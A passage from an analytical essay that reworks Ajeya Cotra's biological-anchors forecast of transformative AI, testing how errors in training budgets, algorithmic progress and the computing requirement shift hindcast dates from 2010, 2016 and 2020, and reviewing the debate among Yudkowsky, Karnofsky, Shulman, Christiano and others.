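A starting budget 20,000 times larger brings the 10% chance forward by seven years but doesn't change the date in the last column. In 2040 the ceiling is about $380 billion and the sum is 36.48, just short of the required 36.5. In 2041 the sum is 36.8, regardless of the 2010 budget.

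The ceiling also limits how much of the error training budgets can explain, so other inputs have to account for the rest. Even a forecaster who expected somebody to spend 1% of GDP every year from 2010 onwards would have forecast 2041. If the true date is 2028, that is still 13 years late, and the forecast's figure for 2028 is 4.1 orders of magnitude too low.

The objection fails if the budget never reaches the ceiling, because the starting level then matters a great deal. On a flat path, a budget of $1 million meets the requirement in 2069, while a budget of $1,000 never does. The starting level also matters if growth is slow. If the budget doubles every two years, capped only at 1% of GDP, a start of $1,000 gives 2051 and a start of $1 million gives 2043. Finally, the starting level matters if the requirement is low enough to meet early. With a requirement of 1e27 FLOP and the fast growth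 in the table, the three starting budgets give 2026, 2024 and 2020.

In the central hindcasts, the budget stops growing quickly at $100 million. For the middle of the distribution, that assumption accounts for much more of the error than the assumed growth rate does. If the 2010 budget grows tenfold every three years instead of doubling every two, but still stops at $100 million, the date moves only from 2057 to 2056. If the faster growth continues until the budget reaches 1% of GDP, the date moves to 2041.

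The $100 million came from assuming that a large technology company would spend 1% of a $10 billion research budget on one experiment. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%. The hindcast's research budget was large enough, but the 1% share was about ten times too small, although OpenAI's $500 million covers several models rather than one.

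Nobody knows yet whether 1% of GDP is the right ceiling for the cost of a training run either. Grok 4 cost about one five-hundredth of that. In January 2023 Epoch AI projected that the most expensive run would pass $233 billion, 1% of American GDP in 2021, in 2032 if costs kept growing as they had since 2009. Allowing for a slowdown, it projected 2040, with a 90% range of 2033 to 2062. Total spending by AI companies is closer to the ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A year of spending at that rate would be about a sixth of the ceiling, though the money pays for serving customers as well as for research.

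The objection is also weaker if transformative AI arrives early. The ceiling keeps a low starting budget from shifting the median much, but the budget can still shift the early part of the distribution. That part matters because a good forecast in 2010 would have given a reasonable probability to the date that turned out to be right. If that date is 2028, a model whose 10% point is 2025 has done noticeably better than one whose 10% point is 2032, even if both have the same median.

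### Cotra's budget in 2020

Cotra's 2020 forecast of training budgets was much more accurate. Her $1 billion for 2025 was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4, while the central forecasts from 2010 and 2016 were hundreds or thousands of times too low. She also underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy in 2025, expecting 4e17 FLOP when the real figure was about 1e18. These two errors roughly cancelled, which is why her prediction for the size of the largest run was so accurate.

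Replacing her $1 billion with $490 million in the simplified 2020 model delays the date from 2047 to 2048. Correcting the price as well brings it back to 2047. If her median was too late, the budget for the first five years was not the cause.

Her forecasts for earlier years look less accurate than her figure for 2025. Hadshar quotes her as thinking it quite likely that a training run costing at least $20 million would take place by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million, and GPT-4 cost $40 million in 2023. But she expected the most expensive runs to remain unreleased, so we cannot tell from the public record whether those two forecasts failed. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she said a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely.

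Cotra's success doesn't mean that budgets had become easy to forecast, since the superforecasters had two more years of evidence and were much further off. But both had access to *AI and Compute*, and Cotra's $1 billion was consistent with the growth in spending it described. In early 2023 Epoch AI came closer still, forecasting $380 million for 2025 with a 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion.

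Cotra's spending path may be too high after 2025. It implies a run of about $1.3 billion in 2026, but the record was still in the hundreds of millions in July. Companies have not become less willing to spend. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because extra work on the later stages of training gave better returns. Cotra had assumed that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as its final run, and OpenAI was already at the top of that range in 2024.

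## The view that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error

Cotra predicted the size of the largest training run of 2025 almost exactly. If her median of 2052 is nevertheless too late, the error is probably in her estimate of algorithmic progress or of the computing requirement. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, attributes it to algorithmic progress, arguing that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices but assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, efficiency would grow about 14-fold at 30% a year, but about 59,000-fold at 200% a year, because it would triple annually.

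### The update behind the argument

Alexander takes his numbers from John Crox's 2025 update of a model Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's model extends Cotra's. Both compare growing effective compute with a requirement, but in Davidson's, AI takes over a rising share of tasks before it can do all of them, and the automated research speeds up progress in hardware and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, this addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements.

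There are two versions of the comparison. The table gives yearly growth factors, so 1.3 means 30% growth. The two training computation figures in the "expected" columns come from dividing the total by the algorithmic factor.

| | Expected (Alexander) | Measured (Alexander) | Expected (Crox) | Measured (Crox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
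| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | about 12 |

The number 3.6 appears twice in Alexander's version, for measured growth in training computation and for expected growth in effective compute. The algorithmic figures are the same in both versions, so the versions differ only in their figures for training computation. This difference matters for the argument because it changes algorithms' share of the gap, which on a logarithmic scale is about three quarters in Alexander's version and only a little over half in Crox's.

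Neither "expected" column describes Cotra's forecast very well, because her assumed growth rate changes. In the simplified 2020 model, effective compute grows about sevenfold a year until 2025, while the budget rises to $1 billion, and then grows 2.3-fold a year.

Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. That figure is the mean of several scenarios that include both new growth rates and a lower computing requirement. The new growth rates alone moved Crox's date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the computing requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, judging that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone gives 2032, and both together give late 2028. So the update is evidence that the growth rates were too low, but it doesn't show that correcting them would have been enough.

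### How Cotra chose her rate

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which she describes in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints. They retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet's 2012 score on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The 2019 network needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved roughly every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also showed that the time to solve a standard set of mixed integer programs on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

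Cotra lengthened these halving times to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could not yet optimise directly for a transformative model as they could for a narrow benchmark, and that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She wrote that she had "spent the least time" on this input of the four, and that some readers would want to shorten the halving times instead.

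The adjustment cost about six years. With a 16-month halving time, the simplified 2020 model gives 2041 instead of 2047.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised this part of the model in 2022. He preferred a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, close to what Hernandez and Brown had measured, and his best-guess version had a median of 2036. That version also assumed a much smaller transformative model and gave less weight to the evolution anchor, so the change in halving time accounts for only part of the 16-year shift in the median. He also complained, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that fixed values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation made the model overconfident. A distribution for the algorithmic rate would have put more probability on early dates even if its centre had stayed at 30%.

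### What researchers have measured since

Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models rather than image models, using data on hundreds of past models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, summarise the 2024 result as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every eight months. (Spread evenly over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is a halving every nine months.) Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the eight-month figure alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models.

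Despite this agreement, the rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Most are inferred from whichever models companies happened to train, and few models have both known training computation and comparable test scores. Ho and colleagues also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

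The estimates may also be too low, because they mostly measure pretraining and miss gains from later stages such as teaching a model to reason. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages together is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 20-fold, with a range of twofold to 200-fold. That figure is for matching the abilities of existing models, which is probably easier than reaching new ones, so it is less useful for predicting when the first transformative model becomes affordable.

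The best comparison for Cotra's period is between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same computation to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI converts the difference into a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Even the low end is well above Cotra's 30%.

However, progress has probably not been steady. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

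More computation and better algorithms both lower the loss, so the break does not measure algorithmic progress directly. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and had spare computing power to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also reports Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it. Either way, a constant yearly rate is at best an average over slow periods and sudden jumps. Anyone looking only at OpenAI's pretraining at the end of 2025 would have had good reason to doubt that efficiency was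 tripling every year.

### Correcting the rate in the 2020 model

The effect of faster algorithmic progress depends on the cap on the total gain from algorithms, which Cotra set at between one and five orders of magnitude. The table shows when 1e35 FLOP becomes affordable in the simplified 2020 model.

| Algorithmic progress | Cap of three orders of magnitude | Cap of five | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
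| Cotra's rate (1.3-fold a year) | 2048 | 2047 | 2047 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate (1.7-fold) | 2048 | 2041 | 2041 |
| Threefold a year | 2048 | 2040 | 2034 |

If algorithmic progress is capped at three orders of magnitude, its rate doesn't affect the forecast date, because even slow progress reaches the cap before the training run becomes affordable. Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast "very close" is roughly right if one also removes the cap. The forecast date is then 2034, which is within the range of current forecasts.

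Removing the cap is a large assumption. Algorithms would have to be almost five million times as efficient in 2034 as in 2020, and there is evidence for only about six of those years so far. But a cap of three orders of magnitude already looks too low, since tripling every year for six years would nearly reach it.

### Correcting the rate from 2010 and 2016

The argument is harder to apply to the earlier forecasts. When Cotra's requirement is restated for older algorithms, a mistake about algorithmic progress before 2020 cancels out, so it can change the date only through its effect on the cap. A mistake about the rate after 2020 can still change the date directly.

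Each row of the next table restates the requirement at a different rate of algorithmic progress. The capped columns limit the gain since the vantage year to five orders of magnitude, as the hindcasts do. The high rate is the top of the defensible range, a halving every 12 months in 2010 and every 13 months in 2016.

| Algorithmic progress | From 2010, capped | From 2010, no cap | From 2016, capped | From 2016, no cap |
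|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central (1.4-fold a year) | 2057 | 2051 | 2059 | 2054 |
| High (about twofold) | 2065 | 2042 | 2062 | 2044 |
| Threefold a year | After 2100 | 2037 | 2067 | 2037 |

With the cap in place, faster progress makes the forecasts later, which is absurd. A tripling every year from 2010 raises the requirement in 2010 terms to 6e39 FLOP and then uses up the whole cap by the middle of 2020, leaving almost no gains for the years that matter. (The earlier hindcast with fast algorithms stayed at 2057 because it kept the requirement restated at the central rate.)

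Without the cap, the high rate brings the dates forward to 2042 and 2044, about 15 years earlier than the central forecasts. A forecaster could have defended the high rate in 2010 using Grötschel's figures, and by 2016 Bixby's results for integer programming were a reason to drop the cap, though applying either to machine learning would have been a guess. So this error was more avoidable than the error in budgets, where even the high path was too low.

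A tripling every year moves both dates to 2037, 20 and 22 years earlier than the central forecasts. On this measure, algorithms account for more of the error than budgets, since correcting the budget moved each date only 14 years earlier. But the comparison is unfair because the budget correction used actual spending up to 2025 and Cotra's modest growth rate afterwards, while the algorithm correction assumes twelve more years of tripling.

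A fairer test corrects only for progress that has already happened. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year between 2020 and 2025, it gained 1.6 orders of magnitude more than at the central rate. Adding only those 1.6 orders changes the 2010 forecast to 2048 and the 2016 forecast to 2049. This removes nine or ten years of error, less than the budget correction does.

The shortfall in effective compute gives a similar picture. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in 2028 and that efficiency triples every year until then.

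| Vantage year | Shortfall in 2028 (orders of magnitude) | Part from algorithms after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 2016 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| 2020 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for over 40% of the shortfall in the 2020 forecast, but only a little over a quarter of the shortfall in the earlier ones. Alexander's diagnosis fits Cotra's report much better than it fits the hindcasts, because Cotra's forecast of the 2025 budget was nearly right.

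With the requirements that forecasters would have found in the literature of the time, progress before 2020 no longer cancels out. A tripling every year, without a cap, moves the 2010 forecast from 2029 to 2022, which is too early, since transformative AI did not arrive that year. The 2016 forecast moves from 2040 to 2029, which looks much closer to current forecasts.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

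All these corrections apply the same multiplier for algorithmic progress to every training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by trying to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of network that current language models use, removed its newer components one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. With all of them, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, while multiplying the individual savings would have predicted 21.7 times.

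They then trained both types at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, and extrapolating to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives a 352-fold reduction in computation. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes a further factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total reduction is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. For a run of 1e16 FLOP, the total reduction is only about 20-fold.

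A 20-fold gain over eleven years is 1.3-fold a year, the same as Cotra's rate. This may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that she erred by applying Hernandez and Brown's result, which came only from small training runs, to runs many orders of magnitude larger. They held performance at AlexNet's level. AlexNet took 4.7e17 FLOP to train, so a network that needed 44 times less took about 1e16. Astral Codex Ten's explanation, which is compatible with this one, is that AlexNet's score had become an easy target on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements.

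If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a forecaster who underestimates budgets will also underestimate algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year simply because training computation grows, by their estimate, 4.1-fold a year. In the 2010 and 2016 hindcasts, the largest run only doubles each year, so by the same relationship the advantage would grow by a little under 30% a year. The difference is about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, roughly a third of the gap between the hindcasts' central rate of algorithmic progress and a yearly tripling. That share of the apparent error in algorithms would then come from underestimating the size of training runs, which was mostly an error about budgets.

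That share is uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI describes an earlier version of the paper as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues also warn that the rate depends on the starting point. The same series of models shows no progress when measured against an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM.

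This matters for Alexander's argument because the Transformer dates from 2017, so the 2020 algorithms in Cotra's model already included it. A rate of progress that comes largely from the switch to Transformers is therefore poor evidence about progress after 2020, though the switch was still to come in 2010 and 2016. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b better supports the claim that she was too pessimistic, because both models are Transformers.

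Better training data probably explains much of what happened after the switch. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 1e19 FLOP. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together that is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. These gains do not require a large budget, since a run of 1e19 FLOP would have cost $10,000 at the hindcast's 2010 prices. Patel and Han caution that carefully selecting data may help large models less, and that the newer designs were valuable mainly for making very large runs possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach and colleagues, finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size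 held fixed.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that dependence on scale hardly distorts the figures AI companies use. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so training runs grow little between measurements. Even in his invented example of two models a year apart, the newer using three times as much computation, the gain is about threefold when measured at the new model's size and 2.5-fold at the old one's. Dependence on scale can distort estimates far more when they compare models across a decade.

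The larger figure is still the right one for calculating an affordability date, because real training runs did grow. Dependence on scale affects only which input the error should be attributed to, and the same is true of dependence on data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. Cotra's training budget covers only computation, so in her model the benefit of that spending would appear as algorithmic progress.

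## The view that the computing requirement was the weak input

Better figures for budgets and algorithms would not change Cotra's estimate of the computing requirement, roughly 1e35 FLOP. In 2021 Yudkowsky criticized both that number and the idea of deriving any such number from biology. If he was right, a forecaster in 2010 could have predicted every chip price and training budget correctly and still had no basis for predicting when transformative AI would arrive.

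### Why good hardware data cannot fix the date

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky treats strong AI as arriving when people can afford the computing power it requires. The amount they can afford rises over time, while the amount required falls because researchers keep learning how to build minds with less computation.

A forecaster needs both lines to find where they cross, however precise the data on one of them. Price data are enough to draw the rising line, but drawing the falling one requires knowing how fast the relevant knowledge grows and how much computation a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky considers a count of scientific papers a silly measure of knowledge but knows no better one. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the computation needed at a given level of knowledge.

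He thinks biology doesn't fill the gap, because it gives only a single observation of how much computation natural selection used, with methods very unlike an engineer's. He compares this with energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks the computing comparison sounds more sensible only because people know how differently brains and chips use energy, but not how differently they use computation.

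Karnofsky answers the analogy in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He would take a forecast based on energy use seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, had become roughly as capable as an insect at an insect's power consumption, and were now approaching the brain's power consumption. He thinks computation is a much better candidate for such a measure. That is a good reason to consider computation relevant, but the affordability date depends on engineers needing about as much computation as the brain does, to within two or three orders of magnitude, and his argument doesn't show that they will.

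Cotra defines the computing requirement in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. She imagines a large team of good researchers with two to five years and as much money as they want. The requirement for a given year is the amount of computation they would buy under the best plan they could come up with. She thinks such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more. This definition makes the requirement meaningful, but nobody can run the experiment that would measure it.

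Yudkowsky's position has its own weakness, which his imaginary Open Philanthropy points out. If biological estimates give no information about the date, he can't know that they are too high. He concedes some of this, but argues separately that the method is uninformative and that his own understanding of AI suggests earlier dates than Cotra's. He gave few dates himself, though *Biological Anchors* mentions an even-odds bet on 2030 that he did not offer entirely seriously.

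### Moravec and the estimate from evolution

Yudkowsky's two main historical cases err in opposite directions. Moravec expected strong AI once computers matched the brain's speed, which they did in 2008 without producing it. Around 2006, someone on the internet added up the operations in every brain that existed before modern humans, got about 1e43, and concluded that AI was a long way off. (Yudkowsky quotes the figure from memory and is sure only that it was above 1e40.) With the central 2010 inputs, the model forecasts 2019 using Moravec's figure and a date after 2300 using 1e43 FLOP.

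Yudkowsky says he could tell in 2006 that the evolution figure was too high, because it is the computation needed by someone with no idea how to design a mind, and people were bound to learn something. He expected them to find a method that needed less computation than evolution, but did not foresee that they would use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors.

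Yudkowsky suggests a scale for anyone who insists on using biology. At one end is the computation used by all of evolution, and at the other is the computation needed to run a single brain. The requirement moves towards the brain end as knowledge grows, and he thinks it has fallen by about ten orders of magnitude since 1960. Spread evenly over 60 years, that is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, close to the 0.15 in the central hindcasts, though he expects large jumps rather than a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's framework already works this way. Her anchors run from one lifetime to the whole of evolution, and her requirement falls every year.

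The Moravec case is weaker than it looks, because Paul Christiano and others dispute what Moravec predicted. In the passage Christiano quotes, Moravec expected that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano takes this to mean that AI would transform the world between those dates. Kokotajlo skimmed *Mind Children* and found a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

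If current forecasts are about right, Moravec's 1988 forecast was, on either reading, better than the central hindcasts that use Cotra's requirement. Karnofsky, whose own median was about 2060, thought that even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for its time. But a good date doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, since Moravec left out the computing needed for training, and the 2010 hindcast that gives 2029 relies on a requirement that was far too low.

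### Thirty years from now

Yudkowsky also suspects that forecasters adjust their loosest inputs until the answer sounds reasonable. If so, Platt's rule that strong AI is always thirty years away describes what sounds reasonable to people. Yudkowsky's other example is the writer Vernor Vinge, who said in a 1993 speech that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In the same speech, he added more carefully that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

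Karnofsky doubts that Platt's rule fits the record. He thought the trend in a collection of past forecasts would put a forecast made in 2020 more than thirty years ahead. A commenter on his post fitted a line to the data and agreed. When the commenter dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff they called arbitrary, the data fit the rule passably and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky adds that "a few decades" may simply have been a good answer for the last few decades.

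The hindcasts with Cotra's requirement don't follow the rule, but a forecaster could easily have followed it by choosing a different requirement. With the central inputs and each year's algorithms, a requirement of about 3e32 FLOP gives exactly thirty years from 2010, and one of about 1e33 FLOP gives thirty years from 2016. In the simplified 2020 model, the figure is about 9e35 FLOP. The biological estimates were so far apart that a forecaster could have defended any of these numbers. The method therefore offers little protection against tuning, though this is no evidence that Cotra tuned her requirement.

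### A bound instead of a date

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by training one enormous model through blind trial and error. He thinks training data could hold progress back, or a breakthrough could make most of the computation unnecessary. He still finds the method useful because it estimates the cost of one very expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time somebody can afford to build it that way, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way.

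From this he gets a chance of at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He also finds any estimate from 25% to 75% by 2060 reasonable, but not one above 50% by 2036.

Such an upper bound holds only if the compute-heavy route works, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He expected a brain-sized version of GPT, trained with 2021 methods, to level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. According to Astral Codex Ten, the evidence so far is against him, because the scaling laws have mostly held and no new paradigm has appeared. This isn't a clean test of his prediction, since companies have also changed how they train models and now let them reason at length before answering.

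The same post credits Yudkowsky with a better argument. He expected early dates because he thought either deep learning or the search for a method that needed less computing would succeed soon. A forecaster in 2010 or 2016 could have made this argument without knowing anything about Transformers. It would have justified moving the central date earlier, but it doesn't determine by how much.

Karnofsky's limit of 50% by 2036 needs separate support, because a forecaster can't infer from a costly route becoming affordable in 2060 whether a cheaper one will be found in 2030. His argument for the limit is that every case for such an early date needs several uncertain things to go right. If the current forecasts for the late 2020s are correct, that judgement was the mistake, and his upper bound on the date still holds.

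Cotra's median is also open to criticism despite the bounding argument. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, she says her estimates tend to be too late because they leave out other routes, but that other distortions bias them toward being too early. She concludes that the output is best read as "a rough central estimate", so it is fair to score 2052, or the hindcasts' 2057 and 2059, as central forecasts. If 2057 is read only as a bound, it isn't wrong if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but a forecaster in 2010 would have learned almost nothing about 2028 from it.

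### Computing power as the input to measure

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on the 2012 paper about repeating evolution, defends the emphasis on hardware. He attributes progress in AI to computing power, research labour and time. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. Much of what looks like progress in software also depends on hardware, because some algorithms become worthwhile only when computation is cheap. He concludes that forecasters should spend the most effort on computing power.

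Christiano gave an example from chess, comparing Fritz, the program that won the computer chess championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have let a team win that championship while spending about 50 times less on computation. Modern hardware would have cut the spending by far more than 1,000 times. By this measure, hardware improved more. But algorithms look far more important if the standard is the level of computer chess in 2015, because the old algorithms basically can't reach it with any amount of computation.

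The comparison with the 2015 standard is the relevant one, because nobody has reached transformative AI and a forecaster can't assume that existing algorithms will get there with enough computation. The chess evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky's view at least as much as Shulman's.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar objection. She argued that algorithms keep changing even if research labour stays constant, and she doubted that older methods could match recent ones with any reasonable amount of extra computation. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm can make good use of only so much computation, and that a new algorithm raises that limit, so its main benefit appears once the hardware has grown. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fit Xu's explanation well, since the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

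Kosoy replied that Xu's account might justify biology as an upper bound but not the neural network anchors, to which Cotra gives most of the weight. Those anchors extrapolate from the behaviour of current algorithms to brain-sized models. If current algorithms stop improving before they reach that size, their successors may need a completely different amount of computation, a possibility that Shulman's defence does not address.

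Shulman argues that when spending on computation rises quickly, the amount people use soon passes through much of the range between the current level and one that would surely be more than enough, so forecasters should concentrate the probability of success in those years. This is his most useful point for a forecaster, and it doesn't depend on an exact requirement. A forecaster in 2010 or 2016 who followed this advice would still have needed to predict the rise in spending.

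Christiano also asked what Yudkowsky would use instead, since a claim that a method never works needs an alternative for comparison. Yudkowsky advises expecting no more than about two years of warning, which might be right but doesn't provide a date that can be tested.

### What averaging the anchors does to errors

Cotra responded to the uncertainty by combining six anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten, their individual faults matter little because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the forecast.

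The simplified model also gives nearly the same date for the medium horizon anchor alone (2046) as for 1e35 FLOP (2047). But this follows from Cotra's weights, which put 35% below the medium horizon anchor and 35% above it. With weights like these, the median has to fall near that anchor even if the outer anchors move by several orders of magnitude, so the cancellation doesn't show that the middle of the distribution is in the right place.

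Averaging reduces error when people make separate estimates of the same thing and some guess too high while others guess too low. Cotra's anchors are competing theories of what sets the computing requirement, and five of the six, with 80% of the weight, use an estimate of the brain's computing power. If that estimate is wrong, all five are wrong in the same direction.

The formula magnifies such an error for the neural network anchors. The number of parameters rises in proportion to the model's FLOP per subjective second (F), and the data requirement rises with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so training computation grows as F to the power 1.8. Moravec's figure for the brain is a hundredth of Cotra's, and using it would lower these anchors by 3.6 orders of magnitude. A requirement of 1e35 would become about 2.5e31, and the date in the 2020 model would move from 2047 to 2037. A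 figure a hundred times Cotra's would move it to 2061.

A strange result at one end of the range can also be a reason to doubt the middle. Almost all the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, because there have been so many of them, and it is hard to believe that the number of worms determines how much computation engineers need. Offsetting this anchor with a low one removes its effect on the median, but doesn't resolve the doubt about how the anchors were chosen. That doubt should be limited, though, because Cotra's figure for the brain has better support. Karnofsky notes that she adapted it from a detailed report by Joe Carlsmith.

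Astral Codex Ten also judges the horizons from experience. It rules out the short horizon anchor because by early 2026 AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. It considers a horizon of years unlikely because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. This confuses the time a person needs to finish a task with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. Nobody has trained a short horizon model with anything like 1e31 FLOP, so nobody knows that it would fail. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, which suggests, if anything, that training with short horizons can achieve more than Cotra expected.

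The comparisons behind Cotra's allowance for the inefficiency of AI are also weak, as David Schneider-Joseph complained in *Open Thread 422*. One uses a V100 chip's computation per watt, which measures the hardware's energy efficiency rather than how well an algorithm uses each operation. In another, solar panels do better than leaves, so nature isn't always ahead.

The effect on the date is moderate. Cotra used an allowance of one order of magnitude, which adds 1.8 orders of magnitude to the neural network anchors. Without it, the requirement falls from 1e35 to about 1.6e33 and the date moves from 2047 to 2042. With the full 2.5 orders of magnitude that the comparisons suggested, the date would have been 2057. The choice of allowance has little evidence behind it and can move the forecast by 15 years.

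### How far the requirement moves the date

The three neural network anchors have medians from 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, a range of seven orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by 0.25 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, each extra order of magnitude delays the forecast date by three to four years, and the whole range spans 23 to 28 years. In the 2020 model, growth averages 0.3 orders of magnitude a year over this range, which puts the lowest median in 2036 and the highest in 2059.

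The next table compares this with the hindcasts, which restate each requirement for older algorithms, and with a run based on growth since 2020. That run starts from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP and $490 million in 2025. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2020 without a cap, and training computation grows 3.6-fold a year until the budget reaches 1% of American GDP in 2032. Hardware prices fall at Cotra's rate.

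| Requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | From 2010 | From 2016 | From 2020 | With growth measured since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e31 | 2041 | 2042 | 2036 | 2027 |
| 1e33 | 2046 | 2048 | 2042 | 2029 |
| 1e35 | 2057 | 2059 | 2047 | 2031 |
| 1e37 | 2067 | 2075 | 2055 | 2034 |
| 1e38 | 2098 | After 2100 | 2059 | 2036 |

The same disagreement about the computing requirement spreads the forecast dates over 57 years in the 2010 run, 23 years in the 2020 run and nine years at the measured growth rates. Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters when there are twelve orders of magnitude to cross. That is close to true at the measured growth rates, where an extra order of magnitude adds about a year before 2032. It is not true of the forecasts people made, because the anchors differ by seven of those twelve orders of magnitude and the forecasters expected much slower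 growth.

The dates in the last column are probably too early. They are based on the largest training run growing 3.6-fold in 2026, but Grok 4's was still the largest in September. Until the budget reaches its ceiling, each year without growth in the largest run delays these dates by about half a year.

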